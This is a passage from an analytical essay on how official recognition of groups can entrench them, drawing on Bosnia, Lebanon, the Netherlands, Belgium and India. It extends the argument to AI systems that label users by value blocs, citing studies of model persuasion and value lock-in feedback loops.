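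Critics have also objected that participants never spoke to one another, although Habermas's theory is about people giving reasons to each other directly. The researchers acknowledged that the system did not check facts or keep a discussion on topic. The statements were also not binding, so the experiments provide little evidence of how dissenters would behave if a group's statement became the rule for an assistant they had to use.

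Later work on much larger discussions gives more reason for concern. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on summarising opinions from about 3,000 people and found that the summaries tended to under-represent minority positions. Each member of a group of five can read the draft and complain, but most people in a group of thousands will never check whether the summary includes their view. A developer would therefore have to ask a sample of dissenters whether they accept the summary, and publish how many reject it.

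## How official recognition can make groups permanent

Dissenters who stay in a group can try to change its rules or wait for the group to matter less. Official recognition can frustrate both hopes by making groups' boundaries or leaders harder to change, a process called entrenchment. A constitution may fix the list of groups, leaders may benefit from keeping it, and people may come to define themselves by its categories. The evidence for the effects on law and leaders is much stronger than the evidence for the effect on how people see themselves.

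### Bosnia's reserved offices

The Dayton Agreement ended nearly four years of war in Bosnia and Herzegovina in 1995, and one of its annexes is still the country's constitution. It names Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs as "constituent peoples" and classes everyone else as "Others", including Roma, Jews and people who decline to choose. The country has two largely autonomous parts, the mainly Bosniak and Croat Federation and the mainly Serb Republika Srpska. Voters in the Federation elect a Bosniak and a Croat to the three-member presidency, and voters in Republika Srpska elect a Serb. Parliament's upper chamber, the House of Peoples, has five delegates from each people, with the Bosniaks and Croats drawn from the Federation and the Serbs from Republika Srpska.

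These rules exclude more people than the Others. A Serb who lives in the Federation cannot stand for the presidency either, nor can a Bosniak or Croat who lives in Republika Srpska. The 2013 census figures in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Kovačević v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2025) give a rough idea of the numbers, children included:

| People who cannot stand where they live | Approximate number |
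|---|---|
| Others | 131,000 |
| Bosniaks in Republika Srpska | 172,000 |
| Serbs in the Federation | 56,000 |
| Croats in Republika Srpska | 30,000 |
| All | 390,000, or 11 percent of the population |

Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, took Bosnia to the European Court of Human Rights. In *Sejdić and Finci* (2009), the court held that their exclusion from both bodies was discriminatory because it had no objective and reasonable justification. It reached similar conclusions in four later cases. Bosnia has nevertheless held five general elections since 2009 without changing the rules. PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, has welcomed a new working group on amendments. But after the October 2026 election, international observers reported in ODIHR's *Genuine competition in Bosnia and Herzegovina’s elections in fragmented political environment* (2026)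 that restrictions by ethnicity and residence were still in force.

The rules are hard to change because the politicians who hold office under them have to agree. Any reform must pass the House of Peoples, where no Other has a seat. If three of a people's five delegates declare that a proposal damages their people's vital interests, the proposal needs a majority among the delegates of each people. Three of the 15 delegates can therefore block it, though the Constitutional Court may review the procedure. An international official with the power to impose laws rewrote parts of the election law in 2022 and 2024, but ending this discrimination also requires changing the constitution.

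Slaven Kovačević, a political adviser from Sarajevo, later challenged the same rules as a voter. He complained that restrictions on who could stand kept him from voting for the candidates he preferred. In 2023 a seven-judge chamber of the court ruled for him, by six votes to one. In June 2025 the Grand Chamber, the court's highest formation, declared the case inadmissible. It found that Kovačević had abused the right to apply by making unsubstantiated accusations against the court's president and giving deceptive information about his recorded ethnicity. It also held that he was attacking the electoral system in general and had not shown direct harm to himself.

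Lawyers disagreed about the decision's consequences. Verfassungsblog's *A Fallen Curtain and Open Questions* (2025), by Joseph Marko, one of Kovačević's lawyers, warned that the decision might in effect overrule the earlier judgments against ethnic quotas. Verfassungsblog's *Not a Curtain Drop, but an Abuse of Rights* (2025) replied that Marko had overlooked why the case failed. Both appeared before the full reasoning, which the European Court of Human Rights announced that October in *Publication of the complete text of the judgment concerning Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2025). The judgment distinguishes a voter's complaint from a would-be candidate's, so Bosnia must still carry out *Sejdić and Finci*, but it makes ethnic quotas much harder for ordinary voters to challenge.

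All this is good evidence that a constitution can preserve a list of groups against outside pressure, but weaker evidence that the list keeps people divided. The share of the population counted as Others fell from 7.9 percent in 1991 to 3.7 percent in 2013, but many of those in 1991 had called themselves Yugoslavs, and Yugoslavia then ceased to exist. Rathfelder (2026), in *Wahlen in Bosnien und Herzegovina*, reports that nationalist parties dominated the October election, on a record-low turnout of 42 percent. Some of the people ODIHR (2026) consulted before the election thought the presidential contest polarised the campaign along ethnic lines. The war could also explain this pattern.

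Schools may pass the division on to their pupils. *Etničke podjele u školama, diskriminacija u izbornom sistemu ostaju problemi BiH* (Oslobođenje, 2026) reports that several cantons in the Federation still run "two schools under one roof", which separate pupils by ethnicity despite binding court rulings. Pupils in these schools have few chances to learn how much the two sides have in common.

### Lebanon's missing census

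Lebanon last held a census in 1932, under French rule. It counted 861,399 people, including emigrants, and recorded a Christian majority, though the Carnegie Endowment (2015) notes that many observers consider it biased towards Christians. The National Pact, an unwritten agreement of 1943, divided power on the basis of that census. The president would be a Maronite Christian, the prime minister a Sunni Muslim and the speaker of parliament a Shia Muslim, and parliament would have six Christians for every five Muslims.

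Those shares gave some leaders a strong reason to avoid another count. In 1960, 54 of parliament's 99 seats were for Christians. If a new census had found that Christians were 40 percent of the population, to use an invented figure, their proportional share would have been about 40 seats. Country Studies reports that the government deliberately avoided updating the census, and that Maronites in particular feared losing their privileges if a new count confirmed a Muslim majority.

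Lebanon's Taif Agreement of 1989, which ended a 15-year civil war, gave Christians and Muslims equal numbers of parliamentary seats. Negotiators agreed on this ratio without a new census and continued to allocate seats by sect. New Shia leaders also gained power after the war. The sectarian categories have therefore outlasted both the original seat shares and many of the leaders.

Voters have more freedom than this suggests. Candidates can run only for seats reserved for their own sect, but voters can support candidates of any sect (FPRI 2016). That gives candidates some reason to appeal to voters from other sects, as Horowitz recommends. But every candidate for a reserved seat still needs an official sect. The Nation's *In Lebanon, a Census Is Too Dangerous to Implement* also reports that people must vote where the census originally registered their family, even if they no longer have any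 connection to the place.

Leaders also benefit when people need their sect for everyday services. The Baker Institute's *Lebanon* argues that communal networks weaken the central government, which makes their communities rely on them more for services. Someone who depends on a sect's clinic or school has a practical reason to stay loyal, whatever they believe. This plausibly explains why the system lasts, but it doesn't show how many people would give up their sectarian loyalties if the state provided the services.

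The system's serious defenders believe it protects minorities and prevents another war. The Carnegie Endowment has found that many Lebanese seem to consider it the least bad option. Rania Maktabi, a political scientist interviewed by The Nation, accepts that it brings stability but calls this "exclusionary stability", maintained by the leaders of 18 recognised communities.

A council of value blocs could develop similar interests. If bloc A received six of ten seats based on a survey and its support later fell, its delegates would have a reason to question or postpone the next survey. They would have a stronger reason if the developer paid each bloc's representatives according to the bloc's size.

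### How categories change the people in them

In *Ethnicity without Groups* (2002), the sociologist Rogers Brubaker argued that scholars and officials often mistake categories for groups. "Croat" on a census form is a category. How much the people in it feel solidarity or act together varies from year to year and needs explaining. Most of the action usually comes from parties, churches and militias that claim to act for everyone in the category. By talking as if a united group already exists, they can help to create one.

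Politicians do not always succeed in deepening ethnic divisions. Brubaker and colleagues studied Cluj, a Romanian city whose nationalist mayor spent years stirring up conflict with its Hungarian minority, and found that ethnicity played little part in most residents' daily concerns. Hungarian schools and churches did more than the mayor's campaigns to sustain a separate social world, because they shaped whom people met.

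The philosopher Ian Hacking studied how classifications affect people who know about them. A person may adopt a label, resist it or behave as others expect. Experts may then revise the label to fit the changed behaviour. Hacking called this cycle a looping effect. The best-known example is multiple personality. Doctors rarely diagnosed it before the 1970s, and early patients typically had two or three personalities. As clinics, support groups and television programmes spread the idea, diagnoses multiplied and the average number of personalities per patient rose to about 17.

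Looping can also undermine a classification. Gay people took a category that doctors had used to describe an illness and built a movement around it that rejected the diagnosis. Hacking's account therefore explains how labels and people change each other, but it doesn't explain why a particular label would become permanent.

In experiments in 1971, the psychologist Henri Tajfel and colleagues told schoolboys that they were sorting them by their taste in paintings, but sorted them at random. The boys then tended to award more money to anonymous members of their own group than to members of the other. The experiments show that a new and meaningless label can produce favouritism within minutes, but not that the favouritism lasts or that the boys' tastes changed.

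### Why the Dutch blocs dissolved

Recognition does not always make groups permanent. The Dutch blocs on which Lijphart based his theory lasted for half a century, but they broke up from the late 1960s onward without anyone having to amend a constitution. The three main religious parties fell from 49 percent of the vote in 1963 to 31 percent in 1972, and by 1980 they had merged into one. The Catholic and socialist union federations also merged.

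One likely reason is that Dutch groups were largely self-determined, so their shares depended on people's choices. When Catholics stopped voting for the Catholic party, it lost seats and could not claim them back by counting everyone baptised a Catholic. No register recorded which bloc a voter belonged to, and no bloc could veto a reduction in its own share.

The Dutch blocs also weakened because fewer people went to church, television exposed viewers to other blocs' programmes, and the welfare state took over work that religious charities had done. The Netherlands had not had a civil war between its blocs, so people could leave one without worrying about who would protect them. Any of these factors might explain the difference from Bosnia and Lebanon just as well as the law does.

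Belgium allows a closer comparison because it had both kinds of group. Its Catholic, socialist and liberal blocs weakened much as the Dutch ones did. A 1970 constitutional reform built its language groups into parliament and the cabinet. Those groups remained central to politics, and by 1978 all three main national parties had split by language. This only partly supports the legal explanation, because the first party split in 1968, before the reform.

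Even in the Netherlands, official recognition had a lasting effect, because public money has kept religious school organisations going after many of the believers left. About two-thirds of primary pupils still attend privately run schools that the state pays for. Most of these schools are Catholic or Protestant in name, although most Dutch people no longer belong to a religion.

### A possible loop in AI

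An AI system could entrench groups even without a constitution or self-interested leaders. Group labels would shape its answers, the answers would shape how users think and write, and later models would learn from what those users wrote. The groups would then look more real in each new set of data.

Experiments by Zhong and colleagues and by Wang, Shan and Ku support the start of this loop. They found that a demographic profile can strongly influence what a model predicts about a person. But the models were predicting survey answers, so the experiments did not measure how often commercial assistants change their advice because of a guess about a user's group.

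Language models can also change people's opinions. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes several experiments. In one, people who wrote with the help of an opinionated model shifted their views on a policy issue. In another, GPT-4 received basic demographic information about the people it debated, and it was more persuasive than its human rivals in 64.4 percent of the debates where the two were not equally persuasive. In a third, short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 20 percent, and the effect lasted at least two months.

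The claim that an assistant's labels change users' identities is still conjecture, because none of these experiments tested whether people began to think of themselves as members of a group. The debates come closest to showing that group labels give a model more influence over users. The conversations about conspiracy theories moved people away from beliefs they might have shared with others.

Developers train models on people's writing and on their ratings of models' answers, so changed opinions can enter later training. Nobody has measured how much of that material reflects the influence of earlier models, let alone of the group labels those models used.

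*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) examines a broader loop in which models learn people's beliefs, repeat them with authority and then learn them again. The paper begins with a mathematical model in which one AI and its users try to estimate an unknown number. Each user keeps receiving new but imperfect evidence. The AI combines the users' opinions and reports the result, which users treat as independent evidence even though it already includes their own opinions.

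Suppose that 100 users each give the AI's evidence a tenth of the weight it claims, and the AI discounts each user's evidence in the same way. A piece of evidence with a weight of 1 reaches each user with a weight of 0.1 and comes back with a weight of 0.01. From 100 users together, the AI gets back a total of 1 and counts the same evidence again as if it were new. In general, the evidence grows on each round trip if

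number of users × AI's trust in each user × each user's trust in the AI > 1

Below that threshold, each echo is weaker than the last and new evidence eventually corrects any error. Above it, the echoes grow until early mistakes outweigh everything people learn later. If trust is equal in both directions, these are the levels at which that begins:

| Users sharing one AI | Trust needed |
|---|---|
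| 1 | 1 |
| 40 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 |

Large populations do not necessarily cross the threshold, because people may trust a summary of many strangers' opinions less than a conversation with a few friends. The formula also does not include groups. But if every bloc had its own AI, each could settle on a different mistake, and later evidence would not bring them back into agreement, which would entrench the blocs. This is an inference from a model about facts, and questions of value may have no correct answer.

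Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop with 100 agents, all played by GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model. The agents held opinions on four controversial topics taken from an online debating forum. In each round, another copy of the model summarised their opinions and presented the summary to them as an expert view, and the agents revised their opinions. On all four topics, the agents converged near one end of the scale. Such a loop can therefore destroy diversity, at least among agents told how far to trust an authority and given no new evidence. The agents all consulted the same authority, so the result points towards one uniform population rather than several rigid blocs.

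The third test used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. Over the year, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. They also found a sudden downward turn in the trend at each of the three points they could study where a newer version replaced an older one.

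When Qiu and colleagues followed frequent users individually, all six of their measures suggested that new model versions reduced variety, but only two results were statistically significant. They call the evidence early-stage and do not know why the drops happened. A new version may differ from the old one in many ways besides having learned from more recent users. The results are consistent with a feedback loop but do not establish one. They also concern variety across all users, not divisions between groups.

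Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, modelled personal assistants instead of a shared one. Each assistant keeps a profile of its user's values, updates it as the user changes, and pulls the user back towards it. Users also learn from their surroundings and from other people. If circumstances change steadily and the influence of other people is set aside, the equations imply that

user's lag behind events = lag without an assistant × (1 + strength of the pull ÷ speed of updating)

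If the assistant's pull on the user's values is 0.2 and it updates its profile of the user at a rate of 0.05, the user falls five times as far behind as they would alone. At a rate of 0.4, the lag is only one and a half times as large. Tomašev and colleagues assume that people trust an assistant that agrees with them, even when both are out of date, so nothing warns the user. They conclude that assistants whose influence adapts are less likely to lock values in. Because they also assume that assistants pull on users' values, their model cannot show how strong that pull is in practice.

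An assistant that kept one profile for a whole bloc could make its members' opinions more alike without moving the bloc away from the others. In the example of the 100 people, differences between blocs account for about 9 percent of the variation in opinion. Suppose the same were true of opinions on a continuous scale, and that each round of use moved everyone a tenth of the way towards their bloc's average, which is an invented figure. After ten rounds, members would be only 35 percent as far from that average as before, and the blocs would account for about 46 percent of the remaining variation. The labels would then describe people far more accurately, because using them had changed people's opinions. No experiment has found this happening.

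### Ways to keep recognition temporary

Letting people choose their own label is not a sufficient remedy. In Bosnia, candidates declare their own ethnicity, but anyone who wants to be president must declare one of three. Choosing a label helps only if people can write an answer that isn't on the list, leave the question blank and change their minds without losing anything.

*AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) makes a similar point about categories in AI systems. In one project, residents and community organisations proposed 634 concepts for judging images of public spaces, and workshops reduced these to six criteria, such as safety and comfort. People could then compare images by those criteria, but could not use their comparisons to change the criteria. Mushkani recommends recording disagreement and abstentions, letting people appeal against a category, and specifying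 what would trigger a revision. These safeguards are sensible, but Mushkani presents them as an audit framework that nobody has yet validated.

People outside every group also need full votes. In Bosnia, people classed as "Others" can vote for the presidency but not stand for it, and in Northern Ireland, Assembly members who register as "other" have less influence on cross-community votes. An AI system can create the same disadvantage by accident. Max-min training raises the score of the worst-off group, so it leaves out users who belong to no group. A developer could avoid this by using groups only to find people the system serves badly, and counting every individual in the final choice.

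Developers can also redraw clusters regularly, but if the old labels have changed users' opinions, the new clusters will partly reproduce the old ones. To avoid this, developers could draw the new clusters from a random sample of users who never receive answers based on a group label. The sample would also help test whether labels change opinions. If labelled users became more like the rest of their cluster and unlabelled users did not, the labels would be the likely cause. Qiu and colleagues think AI companies are well placed to run randomised experiments on this kind of feedback loop.

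Redrawing group boundaries also has risks, because it gives considerable power to whoever does it. In the earlier example of max-min training, moving six people between blocs changed the answer. A small minority with its own cluster may also be absorbed into a larger one the next year, even if its members' needs haven't changed.

Official recognition lapses without renewal only if it has a specific expiry date. Lebanon's 1926 constitution described the sharing of posts among sects as provisional, and amendments in 1990 made abolishing political sectarianism a national goal, but neither set a deadline. India's 1950 constitution did, reserving seats in parliament for Dalits and tribal peoples for ten years, but parliament has renewed the reservation every time, most recently until 2030.

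India also shows that an expiry date is likely to hurt small groups. Until 2020, the government could appoint two members of the lower house from the Anglo-Indian community, people of mixed European and Indian descent. Parliament let that provision lapse while renewing those for other groups. Ministers cited a census count of 296 Anglo-Indians, which the community's representatives disputed. The community had too few voters to defend the seats, whether or not it still needed them.

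The strongest objection to making all recognition temporary is that a majority that dislikes a minority's protection only has to wait for it to expire, while the minority has to spend its limited influence on renewal. The objection is especially strong where the protection ended a war. Croats, who are about 15 percent of Bosnia's population, might not have accepted a settlement that the other peoples could end after ten years. Giving the minority a veto over expiry would reassure it, but would also restore the problem that has kept Bosnia's rules in place.

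A better compromise is to give a minority lasting rights, such as schooling in its own language and safety from discrimination, but regularly review who belongs to it, which leaders speak for it and its exact share of seats. Bosnia, for example, could permanently protect Croats' vital interests and still let a Jewish citizen become president.

The same division would work for AI. A developer could promise to support a small language indefinitely, or to give an indigenous people lasting control over recordings of its speech, because people make plans that depend on such promises. Nobody has a comparable reason to rely on a cluster that an algorithm found in last year's survey, so the developer can discard it when the next survey produces a better one.
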